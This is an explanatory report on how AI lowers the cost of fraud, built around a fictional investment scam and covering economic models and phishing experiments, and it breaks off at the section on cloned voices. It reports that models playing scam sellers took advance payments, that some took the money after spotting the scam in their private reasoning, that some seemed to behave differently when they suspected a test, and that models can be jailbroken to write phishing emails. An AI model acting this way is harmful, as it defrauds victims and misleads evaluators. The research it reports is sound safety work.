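# Who bears the cost when AI lowers the price of fraud

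## How a scam works and who can end up paying for it

A scam is a fraud in which a criminal deceives someone into sending money or handing over access to an account. Somebody has to find the victim, write the first message and keep up a conversation that may last for weeks, often in a foreign language. Artificial intelligence (AI) can now do much of that work. If scams become cheaper to run, criminals may reach more people, or different people, or take more from each. The loss can fall on the victim, a bank, a social media company, the company that made the AI, or the ordinary customers of any of these businesses.

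The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, told Congress in *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026) that Americans reported losing $15.9 billion to fraud in 2025. Actual losses are higher, because most victims never complain to an agency.

### From an advert to an empty savings account

Diane is a 62-year-old school secretary in Ohio with $31,000 in savings. She is fictional, but the scam against her uses methods that investigators have found in real cases.

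The scam starts with a paid advert on a social network. In a short video that the scammers faked with an AI video tool, a famous investor recommends a private trading club. The social network is a platform, meaning a company that carries the posts, adverts or messages through which scammers reach victims. Here it has also taken money to show the advert to people like Diane. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a real campaign that also began with adverts. OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, found scammers in Cambodia advertising a fake dating service to Indonesian men, with keywords such as "golf" and "yachts". The adverts linked to an AI chatbot that played a flirtatious receptionist and passed the men to a chat where human staff joined in.

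Diane leaves her phone number. A telecom company delivers a text message inviting her to a WhatsApp group, where a dozen fake members are comparing profits. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes a similar group chat in which the scammers wrote every side of the conversation and translated it from Chinese in a single block. One member, "Daniel", writes to Diane privately every day for five weeks, asking about her work and her sister. The worker behind Daniel pastes her messages into a chatbot and asks for a warm reply in good American English. The company that makes or supplies an AI model or tool like this one is the developer. When Diane wants to hear Daniel's voice, the worker phones her over an internet line, using voice-cloning software from another developer.

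Then Daniel recommends a fake trading website. Such sites cost little. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders of scam operations in Southeast Asia, many of them survivors of trafficking, for *Love, Lies, and Language Models*. One had heard from a team leader that a copy of a trading site, including its source code, sold for a little over $200.

Diane wires $500. Within a week the site shows a gain of $140, and when she tests it by withdrawing $100, the money arrives. Reassured, she sends $6,000 and then $18,000. FinCEN (2023), the financial-crime office of the US Treasury, described the same sequence of invented gains and a small real withdrawal, and FinCEN's *Dating or Defrauding* (2026) still refers banks to that description. Diane gives the payment orders herself, and her own bank, the sending bank, carries them out. The bank might still have noticed something,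 because FinCEN's list of warning signs includes a run of small transfers to a cryptocurrency firm followed by large wires to companies or individuals the customer has never paid before.

The money goes to another bank, the receiving bank, into the account of a shell company, which does no business. The man who opened the account is a money mule, someone who lets criminals use an account. Within an hour Diane's money has moved to an exchange, a company that swaps ordinary money for cryptocurrency. From there it passes through a string of digital wallets to somebody abroad, who turns it back into cash. FDIC OIG's *Pig Butchering Scams*, a warning from the inspector general of the US deposit insurer, lists wires to shell companies as one common route and direct transfers to cryptocurrency exchanges as another. Banks and exchanges pass this money along unwittingly, according to an alert from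 HSI and ACAMS (the investigative arm of the US Department of Homeland Security and an association of anti-money-laundering specialists).

When Diane asks for her savings back, the site demands a $3,500 "tax". She pays it, and Daniel disappears. She has sent $28,000 and received $100 back.

Each company in this chain saw only part of the scam. The platform had the advert, the telecom company had the text message and the developer had the pasted conversation, but only the banks and the exchange could see the payments. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a real case. OpenAI began investigating a Cambodian network after a lead from WhatsApp and banned the network's ChatGPT accounts, but could not establish how much money the victims had lost.

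### What AI makes cheaper and what stays expensive

Most of the savings come before the payment. Investigators and researchers have found scammers using AI for these tasks:

- Research on targets: a network probably based in Nigeria asked ChatGPT how to reach wealthy people in Latin America through social media adverts, as OpenAI reported.
- Writing: workers paste in a rough draft and ask for a particular tone, such as that of an upper-class professional.
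- Translation: Gressel and colleagues heard of operations working in Arabic, Cantonese, Spanish, Portuguese, French and Italian.
- Conversation: a model drafts the next reply from the chat history, and a few operations have tried having one worker run several chats at once.
- Voices: the FBI includes voice clones in its account of AI-related scams, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026).
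- Video: face-swapping software lets a worker appear on a brief "verification" call as the person in the profile pictures.
- Fake documents: the Cambodian network that OpenAI banned in 2026 produced images of passports, legal notices and stock-purchase confirmations, as well as a cryptocurrency trading screen.

These tasks occupy most of the workforce. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, Gressel and colleagues found that 87% of the staff did nothing but make first contact and build trust, mostly by following scripts. All 34 insiders they interviewed from late 2024 onwards said their operation used ChatGPT daily. The work was not yet fully automated because, insiders said, trafficked workers still cost less than automated access to the models. Those interviews ended in 2025, and the researchers expected falling prices to change that comparison.

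Collecting the money is the expensive part of a scam. A scammer needs accounts at real banks to receive a victim's money and people to move it out before a bank freezes it. In the operations that Gressel and colleagues studied, low-level workers handed each victim to senior specialists for the final extraction of money, and insiders thought that stage and the laundering were too important to leave to a machine. Reaching people also costs money. OpenAI judged that a scam's success depended heavily on how it was distributed, whether by mass texting or targeted adverts, regardless of how much AI the scammers used.

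Receiving accounts may become easier to get. BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, which sell fraud detection, warn that criminals use deepfakes (AI-made likenesses of a person) to get past identity checks when they open accounts. Their foreword to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* from UK Finance, the trade body of British banks, gives no figure for how often this works.

### Scams and unauthorized fraud

Diane ordered every payment herself, so hers was an authorized payment scam, which British banks and regulators call authorized push payment (APP) fraud. In unauthorized fraud, someone else makes a payment from an account without the holder's permission, for instance with a stolen card number.

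The two look very different in bank records. UK Finance counted 3.81 million cases of unauthorized fraud in 2025, with losses of £703.4 million, or about £184 a case. Authorized payment scams made up only 248,070 cases but cost £576.4 million, about £2,300 each. (A case is a defrauded card or account, so one person can appear more than once.)

The categories also overlap. Suppose Daniel had posed as a security officer from Diane's bank, talked her into reading out the code on her phone, and moved the $18,000 himself. She would still be the victim of a scam, because he deceived her into giving him access. But according to the *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, the payment would count as unauthorized under US rules because someone other than the customer started it. Diane would have lost the same $18,000 either way, but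 who must repay it by law often depends on who made the payment.

### How many, how much and how hard

"Who is hit hardest by scams" can mean at least three things. Prevalence is the share of a group that fell victim to a scam in a given period. Money lost is the total that the group's victims handed over. Hardship is the damage relative to what the victims had, so losing rent money is a greater hardship than losing the same amount from ample savings.

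If ten people in a group of 100 lose $300 each, the group loses $3,000. If two people in another group of 100 lose $20,000 each, that group loses $40,000. Fraud is five times as common in the first group, but the second loses about thirteen times as much money. If the ten had almost no savings and the two were millionaires, nearly all the hardship would be in the first group. We can therefore infer little about how age or income groups rank on one measure from how they rank on another, and press accounts often switch between measures.

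Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) is unusual in covering the prevalence of scams, the losses and the resulting hardship together. In its survey of 5,173 US adults, 6% said a scammer had tricked them out of money in 2025. The median loss was $500 across the scams respondents described, which included scams on others in their household. A few very large losses raised the mean to $5,578. Among respondents who described a scam, 46% said it had caused their household at least moderate financial difficulty. One woman in her sixties who had lost $100 said her family already depended on food pantries.

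Diane's case is one of the costlier kinds of scam. In the FTC's records for 2025, investment scams account for about half of all reported losses. Social media is the contact method with the largest losses, and bank payments are the payment method with the largest. The most frequently reported scam type, contact method and payment method are impostor scams, text messages and credit cards.

### The first loss and the final burden

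The first loss is the money the victim has lost when the scam ends, which in Diane's case is $27,900. The final burden is how that loss is divided after reimbursement and pass-through. Reimbursement is repayment of the victim's loss by a bank, payment firm or other company. Pass-through is the part of that cost the company recovers from its customers through higher prices, higher fees or worse service.

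Suppose a law requires Diane's bank to repay $20,000 of her loss, and the bank recovers $8,000 of this by raising account fees. Diane bears the remaining $7,900 of her loss, the bank's owners bear $12,000, and its other customers, who had no contact with Daniel, bear $8,000. Some of those customers may be poorer than Diane. The same arithmetic applies if the law makes the social network or the chatbot's developer repay her instead.

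UK Finance reports £576.4 million in losses to authorized payment scams in Britain, before any repayment. Banks and payment firms returned £354.3 million of it, according to City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims*. That left victims with about £222 million in losses, unless they recovered it some other way. Neither figure shows how much of the repaid money the firms then recouped from customers.

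Repayment also does not undo all the harm. In the Gallup survey, 38% of people whose household got all its money back still described the scam as a moderate or severe financial hardship. One woman living pay cheque to pay cheque got her refund after only three days, but pointed out that even a wait that short can leave someone without money for fuel to get to work.

### What each kind of evidence can show

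An economic model can show which victims become worth pursuing as scammers' costs fall, but its results are only as reliable as its assumptions, and it does not count actual victims. Experiments directly measure whether AI-written messages fool people more often or more cheaply than human-written ones, but the volunteers do not risk losing their savings.

Traces of AI in real fraud, such as chat logs that a developer finds on its own servers, prove that criminals use the tools and for which tasks, but not how much they would have stolen without them. Even the number of AI-assisted frauds is uncertain. The FBI acknowledged that its count of complaints mentioning AI may be too low, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. A victim who talked to a good voice clone may never have suspected it.

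Complaint records are large and detail how scammers made contact and took payment, but they cover only victims who chose to file a report. Victimization surveys ask a sample of the population whether they were victims, so they also reach people who told no agency, but the numbers are small. Gallup's findings about the scams themselves rest on 472 respondents, with a margin of error of about five percentage points, and more for any subgroup. Research on financial inclusion shows who has no bank account or relies on other services, and so who would miss out on protections that run through banks, but it seldom measures scam losses directly. The record of liability rules in different countries shows who repaid whom after a law changed. It is harder to tell whether the law also changed the number of scams, because scammers, banks and technology were all changing at the same time.

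## Theory: whom a cheaper scam reaches

The worker behind "Daniel" spent five weeks on Diane and could easily have spent them on someone who never paid. Scammers run that risk with everyone who answers a message, so they have to choose whom to pursue. Economic models of this choice suggest who becomes a target when conversation gets cheaper.

### Why an absurd story can pay

Most people have heard of the email from a stranger who needs help moving a fortune out of Nigeria. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012), Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research asked why scammers kept using a story that had become a joke. In one online catalogue of scam emails, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the money and another 34% named somewhere else in West Africa.

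In Herley's model, a fraction d of a population of N people would pay if a scammer pursued them. Herley calls these people viable and d the victim density. The scammer makes a net gain of G by pursuing a viable person and loses C, the cost of the attempt, by pursuing anyone else. The scammer cannot see who is viable, but pursues those who look promising enough based on clues such as where they live or work.

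That makes the scammer a classifier, like a spam filter or a medical test. A true positive is a person who pays when pursued. A false positive is a person who takes up the scammer's time and pays nothing. If the scammer pursues a share tp of the viable people and a share fp of everyone else, then:

expected profit = N × [d × tp × G − (1 − d) × fp × C]

A less choosy scammer finds more payers but also wastes more effort. In one of Herley's examples, a success brings in nine times what a failure costs, and one person in ten is viable, so pursuing everybody would earn nothing. With fairly good clues, the most profitable plan is to pursue 82% of the viable people and 18% of the rest. If only one person in 100 is viable, the best plan reaches 34% of the viable people. The number of viable people falls tenfold, but the number of victims falls about 24-fold. The other viable people escape because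 the scammer cannot find them without wasting too much effort on people who will not pay.

Sending the Nigerian scam email costs almost nothing, and the labour begins with the replies, so the scammer can use the email's wording to screen out people who are unlikely to pay. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plausible email brings 1,000 replies and ten people eventually pay $2,000 each, while an absurd email brings 50 replies and five payers. If each conversation takes $30 of labour, the plausible email earns $20,000 and costs $30,000, while the absurd one earns $10,000 and costs $1,500. The absurd email is more profitable because it puts off people who would have talked for days and then refused to pay.

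Herley offered this explanation without data on which emails succeed. *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?*, an essay on the research site Cognition and Culture, calls this perhaps his argument's weakest point and offers other explanations. Newcomers may copy a story that once worked for relatives or friends. Scammers in Nigeria may also need local accomplices, for instance to play a government minister when a victim visits. Or the familiar emails may come mostly from beginners who rarely succeed, while a few scammers with better stories take most of the money.

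There is some evidence that scammers try to save labour. *Victim as a Service* (2025), which used a chatbot to pose as a victim, found Nigerian scammers using the codeword "alaye" early in a chat to avoid wasting time on fellow fraudsters. That supports Herley's premise, but not the claim that scammers choose absurd stories to save labour.

### When conversation is nearly free

In Herley's model, pursuing everyone is profitable when d > C/(G + C), where d is the share of people who are viable targets, G is the gain from a success, and C is the cost of an attempt. If 1% of people are viable, a success has to bring in more than 99 times the cost of an attempt. As C approaches zero, so does the threshold for d, and pursuing everyone becomes profitable even if very few people are viable. Herley thought bulk spam was already close to this case.

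In *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams* (2023), Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan argued that language models would bring the cost of conversation close to zero. In the invented example, cutting the cost of a conversation from $30 to 50 cents raises the plausible email's profit to $19,500, compared with $9,975 for the absurd one. The scammer switches to the plausible email and gains victims who would have dismissed the Nigerian prince story. Nothing in the model suggests that these extra victims are especially old, poor or gullible.

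Cheaper conversations also reduce how much a scammer can lose through bad luck. Herley considers a scammer who finds one person who pays per 1,000 attempts on average. There is a 37% chance that none of the first 1,000 attempts succeeds. The scammer would then lose $20,000 at $20 an attempt, but only $40 at four cents an attempt, so people with very little capital could enter the business.

Herley's model sorts people only by whether they would pay. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, added the target's traits. Phishing means sending messages that trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving up a password, and spear phishing tailors the message to one person. In their model:

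expected revenue = m(X) × p(t, X) × q

expected cost = w × t + C

Here X stands for the target's traits, such as income and gullibility, and m(X) is the money a successful attack would yield. The chance of a click, p, depends on those traits and on t, the hours the scammer spends. The chance that a click leads to money is q. The scammer could earn w per hour elsewhere, and C is a fixed cost per message, such as computing. The paper prints a minus sign before C, but its profit figures treat C as a cost. A scammer who cannot see anyone's traits in advance goes ahead if the average profit across the group is positive.

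Heiding and colleagues filled in the model using click rates from their own experiment and a payoff of $136 per success. For q they borrowed the rate at which clicks on ordinary marketing turn into sales, with a middle value of 2.35%. At average Russian wages, phishing with emails written by human experts would pay about $2 an hour less than an ordinary job, while fully automated phishing would pay about $95 an hour more. The two kinds of email drew almost the same share of clicks, so nearly all of the difference comes from the time automation saves. If the software cost $16,120 to develop, an automated scammer would break even after about 10,200 targets.

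By the same figures, the smallest payoff that would cover the scammer's costs is about $216 with a human expert and $11 with automation. As t falls towards zero, so does the wage cost, and people with little money become worth messaging.

However, the calculation cannot show which income groups would suffer, because it uses a payoff of $136 for everyone, even though the equation allows the payoff to vary with income. It also leaves out the scammer's work after the target clicks, which was nearly the whole scam in Diane's case. Heiding and colleagues warn that the large profits may last only until people and companies adapt.

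### The smallest loss worth taking

*Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues), divided the cost of an attack by its success rate to find the least that each success must bring in. With the attacker's time valued at $100 an hour, this was $13.30 for spear phishing by hand and an estimated $0.34 with full automation. The calculation counted a click as a success and left out the cost of collecting the money. Adding that cost gives the break-even loss, the smallest amount a scammer must take from a paying victim to cover costs.

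Suppose a scammer approaches n people at a cost of c each. A share p of them pay, and each payer loses m. Moving each payment out of the bank's reach costs k, which covers the mule, the account and the transfers. The scammer takes in n × p × m and spends n × c + n × p × k. Dividing by n × p shows that the scam makes a profit only if:

m > c/p + k

Herley's condition for pursuing everybody is the same inequality in other symbols, with the victim density as the chance of payment.

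Heiding and colleagues needed 34 minutes to research and write one personalized email by hand, while an email written with AI cost them four cents. The other numbers in this example are invented. At $3 an hour, 34 minutes of labour costs $1.70. If one target in 1,000 pays and k is $50, the break-even loss is $1.70/0.001 + $50 = $1,750 by hand and $0.04/0.001 + $50 = $90 with AI.

| Cost per target | 1 in 100 pays | 1 in 1,000 pays | 1 in 10,000 pays |
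|---|---|---|---|
| $1.70 (labour) | $220 | $1,750 | $17,050 |
| $0.04 (computing) | $54 | $90 | $450 |
| Nothing | $50 | $50 | $50 |

Cheaper scams could make poorer people worth targeting. A household with only $400 is not worth pursuing when the break-even loss is $1,750, but it becomes worth pursuing when that figure falls to $90.

The bottom row shows that the break-even loss cannot fall below k, the cost of moving the money, however cheap conversation gets. Dinei Florêncio and Herley, in *Phishing and Money Mules* (2010), argued that the shortage of mules was already the main limit on theft from online accounts. As evidence, they cited stolen bank logins selling for around 5% or less of the money in the accounts. They were writing about unauthorized fraud, but scammers whose victims pay willingly often need mules too. Part of k may also be a percentage of the loss. If the mule keeps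 10%, as in their worked example, the $90 break-even rises to $100.

How far AI lowers the break-even loss depends heavily on the wage. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026), a study of whether AI models will carry out a scam, cites a UN estimate that criminals have forced hundreds of thousands of trafficked people to run online scams. If a compound spends only 50 cents an hour on such a worker, the break-even loss for a scam run by hand is already down to $333, so AI can lower it by less than it could at a higher wage.

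The example also assumes that the scammer can tell who has little money. If scammers can't tell, they will message rich and poor alike, in which case poor people were already targets before AI. But scammers often learn about a victim's finances as they talk. A crew that pays its workers by the hour has reason to drop someone who has only $400, whereas a chatbot can continue at almost no cost. Victims may also be more likely to pay when asked for less, which would make small scams even more attractive.

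### Why large losses could grow too

Courting someone for weeks takes far more than 34 minutes. Suppose it takes 60 hours, or $180 at the same $3 hourly wage, and one target in 100 pays. The break-even loss is then $18,000 plus k. Diane lost more than that, so scams on people with savings like hers can be profitable even when humans do all the work.

The scammer is limited here by working hours. A crew that works 6,000 hours a week can court 100 people a week if each takes 60 hours. If AI cuts the human work to six hours each, the same crew can court 1,000. If one in 100 pays $50,000, the crew's weekly revenue rises from $50,000 to $500,000. Much of this work is friendly or romantic chat, which researchers quoted in WIRED's *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* (2026) thought a language model might handle as well as a person.

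AI may also make each attempt more convincing, which benefits scammers most when the target is rich. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) models an attacker who spends money to capture something of value, and argues that AI raises the chance of success per dollar spent. An extra percentage point in the chance of success is worth $5 against a person with $500 and $5,000 against a person with $500,000. Schneier and Raghavan expected scammers to combine language models with the personal files that data brokers sell, giving ordinary criminals targeting that only states could once afford.

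A wealthy person is a good target only if the scammer can get the money out. Florêncio and Herley point out that in 2007 the four largest US financial firms by assets under management drew less than 1% of phishing attacks, while 40% of phishing sites imitated PayPal. Investment firms held far more money, but their customers seldom sent any to strangers. A scammer who persuades the customer to order the transfer gets around part of that obstacle, as Daniel did.

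A shortage of mules would also lead scammers to favour larger payments. If an account can take ten payments before the bank closes it, ten payments of $90 bring in $900 and ten of $5,000 bring in $50,000. A scammer with more willing victims than accounts will save the accounts for the larger sums. Small scams would then need another way to collect, such as direct transfers of cryptocurrency.

### Competition, wariness and decoys

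The discussion so far has assumed a scammer with no competitors. Herley and Florêncio (2008), in *A Profitless Endeavor*, compared phishing to a fishing ground that anyone may enter. Phishers compete for the same limited pool of money, and each theft shrinks the pool by more than the amount stolen, because victims guard what they have left. People keep taking up phishing until the average phisher earns no more than they would in another job.

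In theory, easier phishing can reduce the total amount stolen, much as overfishing can reduce the total catch. Automation lowers the cost of an attempt, so attempts multiply and shrink the pool of money available to steal. Past a certain point, more attempts bring in less money overall.

That conclusion holds only if phishers have already passed the point of overfishing. Herley and Florêncio thought they had, because one survey estimated that 66% of people had received phishing emails. The pool must also stay the same when the technology changes. If AI helps scammers persuade people who would never have believed a crude email, the pool grows, and total losses can rise with the number of scammers. The argument that newcomers drive down the average scammer's income is more robust, but it doesn't imply that victims lose less.

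Public wariness protects some people with very little money, but it also gives scammers a stronger reason to automate. If suspicion lowers the chance of payment from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, the break-even loss with AI rises from $90 to $450, while the break-even loss for scams by hand rises to $17,050.

Defenders can use AI too. Herley suggested planting false targets to waste scammers' labour, but this works less well when that labour costs almost nothing. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026) simulated chatbots that pose as victims to get scammers to reveal their mule accounts, so that banks can shut them. In the simulation, the average scam became unprofitable once decoys made up roughly 55% to 60% of the targets scammers contacted. That is a very high share, and the researchers stress that it describes their model and does not forecast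 real scams.

When the cost of each turn of conversation in the simulation fell to an eighth of its original level, scammers earned more but also stopped abandoning doubtful chats. Decoys then obtained account details in 32% of their conversations, up from 22%. Every simulated campaign ended when the scammers ran out of mule accounts, which was likely because they started with 50 accounts while the defenders had 1,000 email identities. Still, defences that raise k work no matter how cheap conversation becomes.

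### What later evidence can test

If AI mainly lowers the break-even loss, scams should become more common and the median loss should fall. The increase should be steepest among people with low incomes or small bank balances, and for payment methods that make small sums cheap to collect.

If the main effect is on long scams against people with savings, the share of people who fall victim may hardly change, but total and mean losses should rise, with more of the money coming from a small number of victims. If both happen at once, prevalence and the mean would rise while the median fell. In Gallup's 2025 survey the mean loss was already about eleven times the median, but one year of data cannot show whether that gap is widening. Another possibility, based on Herley and Florêncio's fishing model, is that attempts multiply and the total stolen falls.

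None of these patterns would prove that AI was the cause, because cheaper text messages or easier payments could produce them too. The choice of data also matters, because complaint records could miss a wave of $90 losses that people may not bother to report, while a survey with a few hundred victims will include very few of the largest losses.

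## Experiments: what AI does to the cost and success of scams

The break-even loss depends on what each attempt costs and how many people pay. Researchers can measure the cost fairly closely, but how many people pay is harder to measure because ethics boards would not let them take volunteers' savings. Instead, they count harmless actions, such as clicks on a link, app installations or payments by simulated buyers.

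### Phishing emails by hand and by machine

AI still wrote less effective phishing emails than specialists did in 2023, when Heiding and colleagues sent test emails to 112 people. Emails by GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, got 30% to 44% of recipients to click, compared with 69% to 79% for emails that people had designed using a set of psychological rules.

A year later AI had caught up. Heiding and colleagues recruited 101 people for a new experiment, using flyers and mailing lists at universities, and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. They divided the volunteers at random into four groups of about 25, with these results:

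- An ordinary spam email drew clicks from 12% of its group.
- An email by human experts drew clicks from 54%.
- Fully automated emails, for which an AI tool looked up each person online and wrote a personal message, also drew clicks from 54%.
- AI emails that a person had checked, and edited where necessary, drew clicks from 56%.

This experiment produced the earlier comparison of four cents for an AI email with 34 minutes for one written by hand. The 34 minutes is an average over just four people, whom the researchers looked up and wrote to without AI. Most of that time was spent on research. Checking and correcting the AI's work took under three minutes per email and gained almost no extra clicks.

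However, the students in the experts' group all received the same email, an invitation to join a research project, rather than individual emails that took 34 minutes each. If it took half an hour to write, that is little more than a minute per recipient. At the $3 hourly wage in the earlier example, the labour would cost six cents each, hardly more than the AI's four, and the email worked just as well. AI therefore saves most when targets have little in common and each needs a separate message.

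The groups were also small, with about 25 people in each, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of 20 percentage points between the experts and the AI. Only 60 of the 101 volunteers clicked or claimed their gift card within a week, so some may never have seen the email. Heiding and colleagues recorded each volunteer's field of study but did not compare click rates by field, and they reported no results by age, income or education.

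Personal details seem to make phishing emails more effective, unless the details are wrong or out of place, which made people suspicious in one study. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 US workers to rate AI-written phishing emails that contained different amounts of information about their jobs and colleagues. Each extra layer of detail raised an email's rating by 2.4 points out of 100 and the odds that a worker would choose to open the link by 28%. The workers knew that every email was fake, so the results show stated intentions, not real clicks. Francia and colleagues set out to compare emails, not to find out which workers were easiest to fool.

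In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), a study with 70 participants, those who saw AI-written phishing emails rated them as less suspicious, on average, than harmless emails. The researchers had not told them that the study was about AI phishing.

### Older volunteers

*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) tested AI-written phishing emails on older people. Working with Reuters journalists, the researchers recruited 108 volunteers from a large seniors' community in southern California and a seniors' computer club in the north of the state. Each volunteer received one to three emails, for a total of 268. Twelve people, or 11%, clicked on a link. Because the sample was small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 18%.

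The two experiments differed in more than the volunteers' ages, so comparing this 11% with the 54% in the university experiment doesn't show that older people are harder to fool. The AI wrote to each university volunteer about their own work, whereas the older volunteers received general offers, such as a free coffee at a charity event. The older volunteers also knew they had joined a study about emails, and getting several messages within a few days may have put them on their guard.

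Heiding and Lermen had no younger group for comparison and sent no emails written by people. Their result shows that AI-written emails can catch some older adults, but not whether AI catches more of them than a human scammer would, or whether older adults are more vulnerable than younger people. The researchers also did not report clicks by income or education.

The emails came from five chatbots. Eight of the 91 emails written by Meta's model drew clicks, but none of the 40 written by DeepSeek's did. This is weak evidence that one model is more persuasive than another, because there were only nine different emails, five of which drew clicks, according to the insurance trade publication Carrier Management (2025). An appealing offer could account for much of the difference.

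A click also does not necessarily lead to a loss. One of the twelve, a retired physician aged 85, told the researchers that he had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank had declined the payment.

### A week of conversation

Diane lost her savings after five weeks of friendly messages, and a test of single emails cannot reproduce a scam that builds over weeks. Gressel and colleagues studied this kind of scam by interviewing insiders and running an experiment with volunteers.

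Of the 145 insiders, 115 were low-level workers and 30 had more senior or specialist roles, such as team leader or money launderer. They said workers had to find out a target's job, city, family background and investment experience within the first few conversations, and their team then decided whether to continue. The teams dropped people who had little money, seldom replied or kept raising doubts.

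This is direct evidence for a premise of the economic models, that scammers who pay for labour avoid using it on people with little money. The interviews cannot show how common such screening is across the industry, because the researchers found interviewees through charities, survivor networks and existing contacts.

Gressel and colleagues recruited volunteers for what they described as a study of how people form relationships online. Each volunteer exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. One partner was a person and the other an AI system, but the volunteers believed both were human. The AI system waited before answering, made small typing errors and sometimes started conversations. Of the 32 people who enrolled, 22 finished.

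On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of the volunteers (about ten people), and the human partners persuaded 18% (about four). Volunteers also reported trusting the AI more, and sent it 70% to 80% of their messages. One described the AI as "a very good listener". Several were suspicious at times, but nearly all of them accepted the AI's explanations.

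But the human partners were a weak benchmark. They came from the lead researcher's university, had six hours of training and took part as an ordinary work duty. A worker in a scam compound has months of practice and may face violence for missing a quota. The AI also recommended a productivity tool while the humans recommended a puzzle game, which could explain part of the gap.

Installing a free app is a much smaller step than wiring $18,000. The volunteers had also agreed to chat every day, so the experiment could not measure how many strangers would have ignored the first message. Their ages ranged from 18 to over 65 and most had a university degree, but Gressel and colleagues published no comparison by age, education or income, and one based on 22 people would have meant little.

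### Small payments from simulated buyers

Megan Squire of the security company F-Secure tested a much smaller and quicker scam in *I Do Intend to Deliver*, without human volunteers. Ten AI models each played a seller who offers free patio furniture online, asks for a $70 delivery fee in advance (or $35 if the buyer hesitates), and never delivers it. A second copy of the same model played the buyer.

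Squire ran 1,200 of these chats, and in 737 (61%) the buyer paid in advance, usually within three or four turns. The computing cost $18.12 in total, or about 2.5 cents per payment. A real scammer would pay only for the seller's side of the chat, which cost less than half a cent per payment with four of the models and about 13 cents with Claude Opus 5.5. Of the models that took any money, Claude Opus 5.5 collected the fewest payments.

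Squire instructed every simulated buyer to want the furniture and to pay once the seller met certain conditions, so the 61% is not an estimate of how many people would pay. The most trusting buyer needed only an account to send the money to, while the most guarded one wanted evidence that the seller was a real person who could be found again. When the seller went along with the scam, the three easier types of buyer paid in 87% to 92% of chats and the guarded type in 21%, so a different mix of buyers would have changed the total.

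A human victim has no such instructions. Some people would never answer the advert, and others would ask a relative for advice or insist on collecting the furniture themselves. The simulated buyer did not need the $70 for expenses such as rent, and it was told the chat was a simulation. Because the same model played both parts, a high payment rate could mean that the seller was persuasive or that the buyer was easy to persuade. The buyers also had no specified age, income or education, so the test does not show which people would lose money.

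The cost figure depends less on the buyers. Each chat cost about 1.5 cents, counting both sides. Even if only one real person in 1,000 paid the $70 fee, the chats needed to find that person would cost about $15. Real people might talk for longer, and a scammer would still need a convincing listing and somewhere to receive the money. But the cost of conversation would no longer stop anyone from running a scam for sums this small.

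### Which models refuse

The models differed widely in what they were willing to do. Each took part in 120 chats:

| Model (developer) | Refused or warned the buyer | Agreed to payment only on delivery | Buyer paid in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (DeepSeek) | 1 | 2 | 104 |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | 0 | 10 | 102 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 13 | 4 | 99 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super (Nvidia) | 0 | 1 | 92 |
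| GPT-6.1 Sol Pro (OpenAI) | 0 | 29 | 90 |
| Qwen3.8 27B (Alibaba) | 0 | 12 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 41 | 78 |
| Muse Spark Open (Meta) | 55 | 1 | 58 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 7 | 88 | 25 |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 120 | 0 | 0 |

In the remaining chats the buyer walked away or the two sides settled nothing.

Grok refused every time. Muse often broke off to warn the buyer. Claude Opus usually kept talking but agreed to take payment only after the furniture arrived, which protects the buyer just as well as a refusal. Counting only refusals would make Claude Opus look much like GPT, even though GPT took money more than three times as often.

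In 133 chats, the model acting as the seller identified a possible scam, nearly always in its private reasoning, and still took the payment. Some models showed signs of suspecting a test, and most of those did not go through with the scam, but they might be less careful in real use. A scammer needs only one model that will carry out the scam, and six of the ten collected money in at least 89 of their 120 chats.

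Heiding and Lermen had found a similar spread in 2025, when they asked six models to write scam messages aimed at older people. Claude and GPT-5 were the least likely to help. Each of the other four complied with at least 70% of requests in one or more categories.

A larger evaluation from the UK government's AI Security Institute was more reassuring. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) tested fourteen models with series of twelve requests, covering romance scams, the impersonation of company executives and identity theft. Another AI model graded the replies on a six-point scale that experts helped write. Across 20,088 evaluations, 88.5% of replies were refusals or too general for a criminal to use directly, and 5.6% contained material that was ready to use or better. Among models retrained to remove their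 safety limits, that second share was 22.5%.

These results are compatible with Squire's because the two studies measured different kinds of help. Mai and colleagues mainly tested whether a model gives criminals usable plans and information, while Squire tested whether it will talk to victims for them. Someone who already knows how to run a delivery-fee scam has little to learn from a chatbot but can still use one to save on wages.

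Mai and colleagues also used only simple prompting, and expected more skilled attempts to get more out of the models. They tested older models than Squire did, and their study covered only text. It involved no victims, real or simulated, so it provides no evidence about differences by age, income or education.

### Cloned voices

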